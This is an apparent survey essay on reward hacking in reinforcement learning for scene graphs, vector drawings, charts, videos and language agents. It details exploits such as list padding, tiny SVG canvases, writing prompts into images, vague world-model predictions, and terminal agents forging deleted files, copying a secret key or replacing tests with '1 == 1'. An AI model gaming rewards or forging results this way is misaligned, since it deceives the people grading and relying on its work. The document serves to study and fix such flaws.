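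The filter may also have made the objects in the graph too easy to match. If the reference contains only objects that the question names, a model can copy the names from the question. In the trained model's graphs, the average overlap with the reference was 0.957 for objects but only 0.319 for relations. The model answered 95% of questions correctly when at least half of the relations overlapped, and still answered 79% correctly when fewer did. Since it can reach the right answer without a very accurate graph, a rising graph score is weak evidence that the answers are improving.

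Batra and colleagues also found that when they tried to reward every aspect of the output, models drifted towards template-like answers that did well on the individual scores. Accuracy sometimes fell partway through training.

### Charging for anything extra

A designer can also penalise surplus objects directly. In *Graph Edit Distance Reward*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a model to edit a scene graph according to instructions such as "remove big cube". They set the reward to 1 minus the edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one graph into the other. Inserting a missing object and deleting a surplus one both add to this distance, so either error lowers the reward.

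*SceneGraphVLM* adds several terms to a recall reward like R1-SGG's. Its reward for relations is

3 × recall + precision + 2 × F1 − (share of listed relations that match nothing)².

A similar penalty applies to unmatched objects. The table scores the two lists from the earlier example, treating the items as relations for *SceneGraphVLM* and giving each edit a cost of 1:

| Reward | 3 listed, 2 right | 60 listed, 3 right |
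|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1 − edit distance | 0 | −56 |
| *SceneGraphVLM*, relation terms | 3.89 | 2.34 |

Flooding no longer increases the reward, but milder padding still can. Because recall has the largest weight, a list of eight relations that includes all three correct ones gets a higher reward than the list of three with two right. With nine relations, the rewards are equal. Whether this is a fault depends on how much a missing relation matters compared with a false one.

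Penalties for extra items create the opposite incentive, to list nothing. If a photograph has no relations in its reference, any relation the model lists can only lower the reward. Makarov and colleagues removed such photographs from training, about 2% of one dataset, so that the model would not learn to leave the list empty. The incentive can remain for other photographs when the model is unsure. With three relations in the reference, listing a single correct one earns 3 and listing a single wrong one earns −1, so a model with only one guess should list nothing if its chance of being right is below 25%.

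With this reward, reinforcement learning raised the precision of a small model's relations from 0.272 to 0.338 and their recall from 0.194 to 0.217. The model's precision was about three times R1-SGG's, but its recall was lower. The two systems use different base models, so the reward may not explain all of the difference. When Makarov and colleagues applied their method to another small model, precision fell slightly, from 0.230 to 0.222, and recall barely changed. The new terms do not reliably make graphs more accurate, but neither model gained recall by giving up much precision.

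### Guards that cover only part of the graph

*SGG-R³* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an F1 reward to prevent reward hacking, but applies it only to the categories of object in a photograph. A model loses reward for listing a giraffe that isn't there, but not for listing 60 cups when there are three, because "cup" is a correct category and counts once. The rewards for boxes and relations still favour recall.

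Another part of their reward groups similar relations in the reference into clusters and multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of clusters that the model's relations cover. The second is the number of relations the model lists in those clusters, divided by the number in the reference. The second number has no upper limit. If a cluster contains two real relations, a model that lists six close variants of them earns three times as much from this part as one that lists only the two.

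The number of relations per photograph rose during reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and recall also rose, from 33.3% to 52.5% on one dataset. They may be right, since people who make reference graphs leave out many real relations. But recall can rise either because a model finds more real relations or because it pads its list. A person could investigate which happened by checking a sample of the model's unmatched relations against the photographs.

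Ju and colleagues' reward for household graphs has a different loophole. It compares each relation in the reference with the most similar relation that the model lists, so one listed relation can match several in the reference. If a vague relation has a similarity of 0.6 to each of two reference relations, it earns an average of 0.6, whereas one-to-one matching would give 0.3. But the reward does discourage long lists of objects, because it divides the number of correct objects by the number that appear in either graph. That gives 0.50 for the list of three in the earlier example and 0.05 for the list of sixty. A further term penalises long answers.

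*ChronoGraph* scores the names of objects with a soft version of F1, which compares each listed name with its closest match in the reference and each reference name with its closest match in the list. Invented objects with unrelated names lower the score. But if the model lists the same cup under several near-synonyms, each could count as a good match, because the measure does not require one-to-one pairs. Zhang and colleagues also reward the model for producing the right number of graph states, which limits how many steps it describes but not how many objects it lists in each.

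## Drawings, charts and videos that must look like a target

Vision-language models rewarded for listing objects that matched those in a photograph learned to add many invented ones. Many newer systems score a finished image instead. A model writes code for a drawing, chart or table, a program called a renderer turns the code into an image, and the reward measures how closely the image resembles a reference picture or fits a description. Anything extra usually makes the image look less like the target. Other models generate video and earn reward if it ends in a target state.

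### Learning from rendered drawings

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained vision-language models to copy images as SVG, a text format that describes a drawing as shapes, lines and colours. The models first learned to predict the next piece of code from 1.7 million images paired with their code, but got no feedback on how the finished drawing looked. The researchers then used reinforcement learning. For each image, the model wrote 64 versions of the code, a renderer drew them, and training reinforced the versions that scored above the group's average.

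One part of the reward compares pixels. It rescales the pixel values of both images to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and subtracts the mean squared difference from 1. If ρ is the correlation between the two images, the mean squared difference is 2 − 2ρ. The reward has a floor of −1, so it is

r = max(2ρ − 1, −1).

In one part of the reward, a perfect copy earns 1 and a drawing with no correlation to the reference earns −1. Rescaling removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, so a faint grey copy of a black drawing would also earn 1. Other parts compare edges and embeddings, and one rewards short code.

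Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a model to draw from written descriptions, using CLIP's similarity between the picture and the description as a reward. They describe three exploits across these experiments and explain why each one scored well, but do not say how often it occurred or how much it raised the reward.

### Shrinking the canvas

An SVG file declares the size of its drawing area, called the viewBox. The training program originally used the model's viewBox to set the resolution of the rendered image, and shrank the reference image to match. The model learned to declare tiny viewBoxes, such as one unit by one unit.

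At that size, nearly all the detail disappears from both images. A red disc on a white background shrinks to roughly one pink pixel, and so does a red square with the same area. The model can match either one just by filling its canvas with the right shade of pink. This exploit attacked the renderer. The pixel comparison worked correctly, but the model controlled the resolution of the images being compared.

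The fix was to render every drawing at the size and proportions of the reference image, whatever dimensions the model's code declares. *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed 256 by 256 canvas for all drawings. Either rule closes this loophole completely, which is unusual among fixes for similarity rewards. The designer can take away the model's control over resolution without needing a way to recognise bad drawings.

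### Shortening the code

The second exploit attacked the length term. Models often write far more code than a drawing needs, sometimes repeating the same commands until they reach the limit. To discourage this, Rodriguez and colleagues rewarded short code. If L is the length of the model's code and L* the length of the reference code, the reward is

1 − (max(0, L − L*/2) / L*)²,

with a floor of −1. Code as long as the reference earns 0.75, and code half as long earns the full 1. The model wrote shorter and shorter code until training collapsed and its output became unusable.

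The researchers say that the reward kept rising as the code shrank below half the reference length. But the formula they print is flat there, so it neither rewards nor penalises further shortening. A model that training has already pushed towards shorter code could overshoot without losing any of this reward. The model gamed the reward before its code collapsed, when it gained reward for leaving things out. The collapse itself was not a successful exploit, because unusable code cannot earn much from the image comparison.

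They first tried giving a reward of −1 to any code below half the reference length. They found it more stable to give the length term a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raise it gradually. If the pixel reward and the length term both have a weight of 1, cutting the code from full length to half adds 0.25 to the reward, which offsets a fall of 0.125 in the correlation between the images. If the length weight is 0.1 instead, the same cut offsets a fall of only 0.0125. The model therefore has to learn to draw accurately before it can gain much reward from writing shorter code.

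The length term in *RefineSVG* removes most of the incentive. It stays at 1 until the code is one and a half times as long as the reference, then falls smoothly to 0 at three times the length:

| Code length compared with reference | Reward in 2025 formula | Reward in 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 0 | 1 |
| 2 times | −1 | 0.75 |
| 3 times | −1 | 0 |

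With the newer formula, a model gains nothing from this term by writing less code than the reference. The term still shortens answers. Late in training, the smaller of the two *RefineSVG* models wrote about 800 tokens per answer with the term and about 1,500 without it. Neither formula penalises code that is too short, so only the image comparison can detect that something is missing.

### Writing the prompt in the picture

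The third exploit appeared when the model drew from descriptions. SVG has an element for displaying text, and the model learned to use it to write the exact prompt across the picture. If asked for a purple clipboard, such a model could earn a high score by displaying the words "purple clipboard". The exploit relied on CLIP's embedding, which placed a picture of the words close to the words themselves, probably because captions on the web often repeat text visible in the picture.

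Rodriguez and colleagues now delete text elements before rendering, along with similar elements that spell out the prompt. This also deletes legitimate text, such as the word on a stop sign. Letters drawn from ordinary lines and curves would be harder to filter out. They also added a vision-language model that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the drawing matches the description. A model that can read might still favour a picture with the prompt written on it, so deleting the text is the more direct fix.

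The judge gave a stronger training signal than CLIP, which was trained mainly on natural images and is poor at scoring abstract drawings. On descriptions of photographs, training raised the average accuracy rating from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. These ratings came from a larger model in the same family as the training judge, so the two may share weaknesses that the drawing model could have exploited.

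### After the fixes

The final models did much better at copying images than those without reinforcement learning. On a set of difficult drawings, the 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error fell from 8.60 to 4.01. Its code went from an average of about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference to about 250 tokens longer, so the length collapse had not returned.

Results were less clear on icons, which the models had not trained on. Pixel error rose from 6.16 to 7.38, but similarity as measured by DINO, a vision network trained without captions, also rose, from 85.2 to 90.0. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that icons often consist of thin black lines, so a tiny shift changes many pixels without making the icon look much different. That is a reasonable defence for icons, but in a chart the same shift can change the data shown.

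### Charts that look right but show the wrong data

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn pictures of charts, tables and drawings into code. It includes a copied chart with a DINO similarity to the original above 0.99, even though the colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis are wrong. DINO learned to give similar embeddings to images with the same general content, even if something has moved or changed size. This helps it recognise a dog in different photographs, but it also gives a chart with misplaced bubbles an embedding similar to that of a correct one.

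A correct copy of this chart could score at most 0.01 higher. Training can still use a gap this small, since it often compares each attempt with others for the same image and rescales the differences. But an unimportant change, such as a different background shade, might move the score by more than 0.01, and the model would then learn to fix the background before the data.

Comparing code instead of images has a different weakness. TEDS, a common measure for tables, treats each table's code as a tree and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. One copy scored 0.92 out of 1 despite the wrong header structure and wrong numbers in its cells.

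These examples show that false positives exist, but not that a model will learn to produce them. To test whether models would, Liu, Ding and colleagues trained models on each reward. When the reward was DINO similarity or a comparison of the chart code, the models' scores rose quickly and then levelled off, which the researchers call consistent with reward hacking.

A plateau is weak evidence of gaming, however, because a reward also levels off when a model has learned everything it can teach. The table shows average scores on separate tests, with higher scores being better. The chart and table results start from the same model, and the drawing results from another:

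| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on DINO similarity | Trained on Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Tables | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Drawings | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

The curves come from the chart task, where training on DINO similarity improved the separate test score by 6.5 points. A second chart model improved by 5.1 points. These improvements suggest that the curves reflect saturation rather than gaming.

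The DINO reward lowered scores on tables by 11.5 points. Tables consist mostly of exact text, and the DINO embedding barely distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so a model earns little extra reward for copying numbers correctly. The model may have gamed the reward, or it may have drifted because the reward was too uninformative. The published comparison does not show whether the DINO score rose as quality fell, so it does not settle which happened. The smaller drop on drawings could also have either cause.

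The best evidence of gaming comes from training with TEDS as the reward. The reward rose steadily during training, but the average of seven test scores for tables fell from 76.8 to 74.8. TEDS barely improved on the test tables, while the number of edits needed to correct the text rose sharply, from 23.2 to 31.6 on one set. However, the fall in the average was small, and one of the seven scores improved by 3.3 points.

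### Listing the differences

Visual-ERM is a vision-language model that compares the reference image with the rendered copy and lists the errors, with the type, location, description and severity of each. Liu, Ding and colleagues trained it on pairs of images with errors that strong models inserted deliberately or that weaker models made on their own. GPT-5-mini labelled the errors.

To turn the list into a reward, the system adds up the severities to get a total S, divides by the largest total in the batch and subtracts the result from 1:

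r = 1 − S / S_max.

Three copies with totals of 2, 5 and 10 earn 0.8, 0.5 and 0 points, and each earns 1 more if its code renders. A misplaced bubble now has its own penalty, however similar the rest of the chart looks.

Training on this reward gave the best results on all three tasks, and the reward kept rising throughout training on charts. Given the separate tests, gaming is unlikely to explain that rise. But Visual-ERM still misses many errors. On 1,335 pairs of images with errors checked by experts, its F1 score for finding them was 42.1%, compared with 29.5% for a general model almost 30 times its size. For drawings, Visual-ERM scored only 28.3%. A model trained against Visual-ERM for longer could learn to make the errors that Visual-ERM misses.

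Adding up severities might also reward leaving things out. Suppose Visual-ERM lists twenty errors of severity 1 for a chart with twenty slightly misplaced points, but only one error of severity 5 for a chart with no points at all. The empty chart would earn more. Whether this can happen depends on how Visual-ERM grades missing content, and the researchers do not report a model exploiting it.

### Using differences as feedback

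A list of differences can also help a model correct its work without further training. When Liu, Ding and colleagues gave a chart model three rounds of feedback from Visual-ERM, its score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, nearly as much as it did with reinforcement learning. When the model reviewed its own work without Visual-ERM, its score fell to 65.7.

*RefineSVG* uses a simpler kind of feedback. After the model writes a first draft, a program measures how much the drawing differs from the target in brightness, colour and edges, and combines these differences into a heat map with the worst areas in red. The model then receives the target, its own drawing and the heat map, and writes a corrected version. When the researchers trained the larger model without the heat map, showing it only its drawing, pixel error rose by about 10%.

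The heat map helps the model find its mistakes but is not part of the reward, so the model cannot raise its reward by making the map look better. The reward depends only on the corrected drawing and combines pixel error (30%), DINO similarity (50%) and the length term (20%). If the code is missing or does not render, the reward is −0.5.

DINO similarity below 0.3 counts as zero, but this threshold removes only drawings that look completely wrong. Varying it between 0.2 and 0.5 barely changed the results. A chart with a similarity of 0.99 would pass easily, so the reward relies on pixel error to catch wrong details. The trained models did much better on two image measures outside the reward. This is some evidence against gaming, but the researchers did not test for it directly.

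### Rewarding each stroke

A reward for the finished drawing doesn't tell the model which lines of code helped. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, render the drawing after each command and reward the change in similarity:

Δⱼ = Fⱼ − Fⱼ₋₁,

where Fⱼ is the similarity between the target and the drawing after command j. They used this for SVG and for TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams.

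If the changes all count equally, this is potential-based shaping without discounting, so drawing a useful shape and then covering it earns nothing overall.

In practice, the method gives each token more credit for changes in similarity that follow soon after it. A change d tokens later counts for λᵈ of its value, and λ = 0.9 worked best. Suppose a shape raises the similarity by 0.2, and a stroke 30 tokens later covers it and lowers the similarity by 0.2. The last token of the shape gets 0.2 − 0.9³⁰ × 0.2 ≈ 0.19. That token keeps nearly all its credit even though the shape adds nothing to the finished drawing, and the penalty falls mainly on the stroke that covered it.

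The method also rewards the finished image, because a model could otherwise make good progress and then stop too early. Using both rewards gave better drawings than either alone. Kaduri and colleagues did not test whether models gamed the partial drawings. For SVG, they measured similarity with the same rescaled pixel comparison that Rodriguez and colleagues used, so rewarding individual strokes does not correct for what that comparison misses.

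### A still picture in place of a video

A video can end in the right state without showing how anyone got there. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoForge*, tested whether their reward would accept this. Their model generates first-person videos of tasks such as pouring coffee, starting from a single picture and an instruction. The reward has four parts:

- **Goal completion.** Does the video show someone performing the task, and does its last frame match a picture of the target state?
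- **Scene consistency.** Does the setting stay the same as in the starting picture?
- **Temporal causality.** Do movements obey physics, and do causes come before their effects?
- **Perceptual fidelity.** Is the picture clear and realistic?

GPT-5.5 scored the first three parts during training. To test the reward, the researchers made a video that repeated the picture of the target state in every frame. The video scored 0.82 for visual alignment, the part of goal completion that compares the last frame with the target, but only 0.21 for temporal causality and 0.30 for scene consistency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with a median of 0.68 for videos the model had generated.

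The researchers constructed this probe themselves; their model did not learn to do it. The probe shows that a reward based only on the last frame would have given a high score to a video in which nothing happens. The researchers do not report visual alignment scores for the generated videos, so it is unclear whether the still picture would have scored higher than those videos on visual alignment alone.

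Training could favour the exploit even if it scores below the median, because training favours videos that score above the average of six attempts at the same task. If the six attempts at a difficult task averaged less than 0.44, training would favour a still picture among them. A video that held the starting picture for most of its length and then dissolved into the target might score higher than this fake, because it would keep the original setting in view for longer.

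Other experiments support scoring the whole video. The table compares the error in the videos' motion, which was not part of the reward, after different kinds of training:

| Reward used in the final stage of training | Motion error |
|---|---|
| No final stage | 3.92 |
| Each frame scored separately | 4.05 |
| Whole video, with scores shuffled between videos | 4.21 |
| Whole video, without temporal causality | 3.70 |
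| Whole video, all four parts | 2.83 |

Motion was slightly worse when frames were scored separately than when there was no final stage. Good frames can still form a video in which events happen in the wrong order or an object moves before anyone touches it. Leaving temporal causality out of the score lost most of the improvement, even though the other parts of the score still applied to the whole video.

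People who rated the videos without knowing the reward scores also preferred the trained model. Their average rating for how well a video followed its instruction rose from 3.94 to 4.75 out of 5, so the improvement was not limited to GPT-5.5's scores. However, according to the training details, the model generated all 12,000 scored videos before this training stage, so it had little opportunity to try exploits and build on those that worked.

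## Language agents scored on predicted or final states

A video that repeats a picture of the target in every frame matches the target without showing anyone do the task. Language agents can also earn reward for matching, in two ways. In the first, a language model predicts what its environment will show next and earns reward if the prediction resembles what appears. The model controls only its prediction. In the second, an agent works on files or a database and a program compares their final state with a target, so the agent can change the state being scored.

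### Rewarding a prediction

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a training stage that teaches a language model how its environment responds to actions. The researchers used two standard sets of tasks, ALFWorld and τ²-Bench. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, so an agent might type "go to countertop 1" and receive a list of the objects there. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company by talking to a simulated customer and using software tools.

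The researchers first let the model act in each environment and recorded every action with the text that followed. During training, the model receives the history and the next action, reasons about them, and writes a prediction ŝ of the next state s. A separate, fixed embedding model turns both texts into embeddings, E(ŝ) and E(s). The reward is

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise.

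The threshold τ was 0.2 in ALFWorld, so the cosine similarity had to exceed 0.8. Like BiMI's yes-or-no reward, this reward is zero when the similarity falls just short.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the model completes any tasks, so task success is a separate measure. The researchers also trained models on scores from a language-model judge with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the models it judged. One version of the judge gave 0 or 1, and the other could give partial credit. The table shows how often the trained models then completed tasks:

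| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, with a threshold | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Judge, 0 or 1 | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, partial credit | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |

In ALFWorld, the embedding reward more than doubled success, while the judge that gave partial credit made the model much worse. In τ²-Bench, neither judge changed results by more than the variation between runs.

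The τ²-Bench reward combined embeddings with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. About 60% of the next states are tool responses, often in a structured format with named fields. The researchers used ROUGE-L for these responses because a missing field may barely change the embedding. This part of the reward also gave partial credit, in steps of 0.2. With embeddings alone, success was 34.7%, only one point above the judge that gave partial credit.

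### An empty prediction that passed

The paper's appendix includes one hacked answer. The agent was looking for a tomato in ALFWorld and was about to go to countertop 1. The model predicted that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it. The real observation listed an apple, bread, knives, a potato and other objects. The prediction named none of them. The judge still gave it a score of 1.0, although the judge's instructions required all the important task-related information to be present.

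A vague prediction like this is hard to call false because it fits almost anything the agent might find. Partial credit can further encourage vagueness, because a vague prediction may reliably earn a middling score while a specific one risks a low score. Giving no credit below a threshold removes that incentive if vague predictions score below it.

Partial credit may have done so badly in ALFWorld because it gave models an incentive to be vague, but the evidence is limited. The printed example comes with the instructions for the judge that gave 0 or 1, and the paper has no example from the judge that gave partial credit. It also doesn't report how often models wrote empty predictions or whether the judges' scores rose during training.

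Low task success could have another cause. The researchers normally removed most of the easy-to-predict examples. When they kept them, task success in ALFWorld also collapsed under the embedding reward, to 2.9%. They attribute this to invalid actions, which made up 43.2% of the model's recorded actions. When they used scripted recordings without invalid actions and kept the easy examples, task success was 22.0%.

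Human judgments provide better evidence that training on the embedding reward really improved the model's predictions. Two people judged 100 predictions from each model in each environment, without knowing which model had written them. The share that included everything critical to the task rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench. On a larger sample, the share that met the reward's standard rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ²-Bench. The gap between the reward and the human judgments grew from about 6 points in both environments to 9 in ALFWorld and 13 in τ²-Bench. Training may have favoured some false positives, but with so few human judgments, the increase could also be due to chance.

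### Why the embedding did better

The judge had to decide whether a prediction showed a real understanding of the environment, so it could interpret the prediction generously. The embedding model only measured how similar two texts were. A prediction that merely says there will be a list of objects is unlikely to be as close to the real list as one that names likely objects. This protection depends on the threshold. The researchers warn that a cosine distance limit above about 0.5 encourages generic descriptions, while one below 0.1 nearly requires the exact text.

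An embedding can still miss the one detail that matters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, give the example of a predicted shopping page that is almost perfect but leaves out the product the agent needs. They compared how several scorers rated predictions with irrelevant content missing and predictions with the needed object missing:

| Scorer | Irrelevant content missing | Needed object missing |
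|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| BERTScore, which compares word embeddings | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| Huang and colleagues' reward | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three scorers gave a higher score to the prediction that would mislead the agent, because it kept more of the original text. Huang and colleagues constructed these errors themselves rather than finding them in a trained model's predictions.

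Their own reward measures whether a prediction would lead an agent to the same next action. A fixed language model, the reference agent, receives the real state and then the predicted one. Let ℓ_real and ℓ_pred be the average log-probability per token that it gives to the recorded next action in each case. The reward is

r = exp(−|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|).

If the needed product disappears and the log-probability falls from −0.2 to −2.2, the reward is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. If only irrelevant products disappear and the log-probability falls to −0.3, the reward is 0.90. The formula also penalises a prediction that makes the right action too obvious.

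To test the trained models, Huang and colleagues let agents choose actions inside the predicted shop, then replayed those actions in the real one. They measured how often the replayed actions solved tasks that the agent could solve when acting directly in the real shop. For a small agent, Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 34.5% to 48.3%, while training on word overlap lowered it to 31.0%. For GPT-5, it rose only from 73.0% to 74.0%. Qwen3-8B, which had the largest gain, was also the reference agent that supplied the reward. The method requires running a second language model on every prediction. It also checks only the next action, so a prediction could leave out something the agent needs five steps later without losing any reward.

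*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such prediction models, says that rewards based on exact matches or word overlap avoid reward hacking by construction because a fixed rule computes them. This is true only of exact matches with a target the model can't change, since no other text earns the reward. Word overlap gave a score of 0.961 to a prediction that left out the needed object.

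### When the agent can change the state

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* uses real next states recorded before training, so the model could not affect them. An agent that earned the same reward while acting could choose actions with predictable results. For instance, it might repeat an invalid command because the command always returns the same error message.

An agent scored on the final state can go further and forge the target state directly. A better measure of similarity does not prevent this, because an embedding, a judge and an exact comparison would all give full marks to a forged file that is identical to the target. The embedding's advantage in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence about which scorer would be safer for an agent that edits files.

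### Forging the final files

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Test programs checked the results and supplied the reward. The researchers then briefly reviewed their 9-billion-parameter model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks, and found two clear cases of what they call reward hacking.

In the first, the agent had to extract information from financial documents and save it in a table. It accidentally deleted the documents, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the table by hand. It wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". The run scored 0.

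In the second, the agent had to recover a cipher's secret key by analysing encrypted messages. It copied the key from inside the encryption program instead. In its reasoning, the agent described this as cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway. This run also scored 0.

Neither run gained any reward, so both were failed attempts at reward hacking. Ivison and colleagues don't report how often the model made such attempts or whether it made them before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training taught this behaviour.

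Training could have encouraged it, because many of the original training tasks were easy to cheat on. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, classified 76.4% of them as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as giving away the answer or the tests. It then rewrote more than 12,000 tasks, and the researchers dropped about 1,000 others. Training on the repaired tasks instead of the originals raised the success rate from 59.8% to 65.6% on one set of test tasks and from 27.3% to 29.6% on another, although the second increase is small enough to be chance. The agent that forged the files had trained on the repaired tasks, but some of these may still have had weak tests, because the researchers did not have the model classify them again.

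### Checking where the results came from

If the agent had guessed the right values, a test that checked only the table would have passed it. A grader can catch the placeholder files by recording each source document's checksum, a short code that changes if the contents do. This takes almost no effort, but it would wrongly fail an agent whose task required it to edit the documents. It would also miss an agent that left the documents alone and invented the table.

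The grader can catch invented results by running the agent's program on new documents with known contents. This works only if the task requires a reusable program and someone prepares the extra documents. A backup that the agent can restore but not edit would remove the motive for this forgery, since the agent could recover from its mistake.

For the cipher task, the grader could keep the key in a separate program that encrypts messages but doesn't reveal how. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends isolating agents from correct answers in this way. It shows that without such isolation, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, without solving any of them. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the password only prevented the agent from reading them, so it could still replace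 them with a test such as "1 == 1". Restoring the tests from a protected copy before grading would prevent this.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent can match the target without changing anything if the target is the same as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. τ-bench compares the final database with a target and, for some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

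Some τ-bench customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task requires no particular text from the agent, an agent that immediately stops also passes. Zhu and colleagues report that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%.

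An agent that printed all the data scored slightly higher still, at 40% and 9.6%. It also passed tasks that required a piece of text from the database, because the grader checked only whether the reply contained that text.

Zhu and colleagues designed these agents to test the benchmark, and neither learned its behaviour from a reward. But an agent in training could learn the same shortcut. If it passed 35% of the airline tasks by trying to help, it would earn more reward by ignoring every customer.

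One remedy is to require a clear refusal in the agent's reply. The grader must then recognise different ways of refusing, and a language model used for this might again grade too leniently. Another remedy is to pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that did nothing would then fail every pair, but someone would have to write the extra tasks. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the score of an agent that does nothing, which takes little effort and reveals the problem but doesn't fix the reward.

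### Looking for side effects

A comparison that covers only the files or settings relevant to a task can miss damage elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs. They recommend checking both the parts of the system that should change and the parts that should stay the same.

A strict comparison can also reject harmless changes, as the rule against moving other objects did in the drawer experiment. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar problem in τ-bench. In some tasks, the database comparison rejected a legitimate alternative solution because the solution changed something, even though a check of the agent's replies accepted it. To avoid this, a designer has to list every acceptable final state or specify which changes are harmless, and both take more work as tasks become more open-ended.

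### Checking how the agent got there

Even a complete comparison of final states can't show whether an agent followed the rules along the way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes false success from corrupt success. In a false success, the agent says it has finished but the outcome is wrong, which a database comparison can detect. In a corrupt success, the database is right but the agent broke a rule or made something up, so detecting it requires checking the process.

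Cao and colleagues measured corrupt success by having GPT-5 read whole τ-bench conversations, including the agent's tool use. GPT-5 checked whether the agent followed the company's policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions. A success counted only if the agent passed all six checks.

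| Agent | Retail, before → after checks | Airline, before → after checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Depending on the agent, 27% to 78% of successes failed at least one check. Mistral-Large-3 had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks but fell behind it once the checks were applied. A reward based on the final database would miss these failures, but they don't show that the agents were gaming a reward, since many could be ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong refund calculation.

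The checks require a large language model to read every conversation, and two of the six also need a written policy. All violations count equally, so misdescribing a rule is treated as being as bad as breaking one. When the researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes the judge found in the airline tasks, they confirmed about 94–95% for each agent. Most of the false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable", or from conversations that the simulator ended too early. But the researchers reviewed only cases the judge had flagged, so the results don't show how many violations it missed. Training an agent on the judge's verdicts could reinforce those missed violations.

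Programs can do some of this checking without a judge. Cao and colleagues compared the agents' recorded actions with the actions each task required, and found an extra action in 155 of the 171 cases where the judge had reported a harmful or forbidden one. An agent can't change the result of this comparison through what it says if it can't edit the log of its actions. But the check needs a list of required actions, so it can penalise an agent that finds another legitimate way to do the task.
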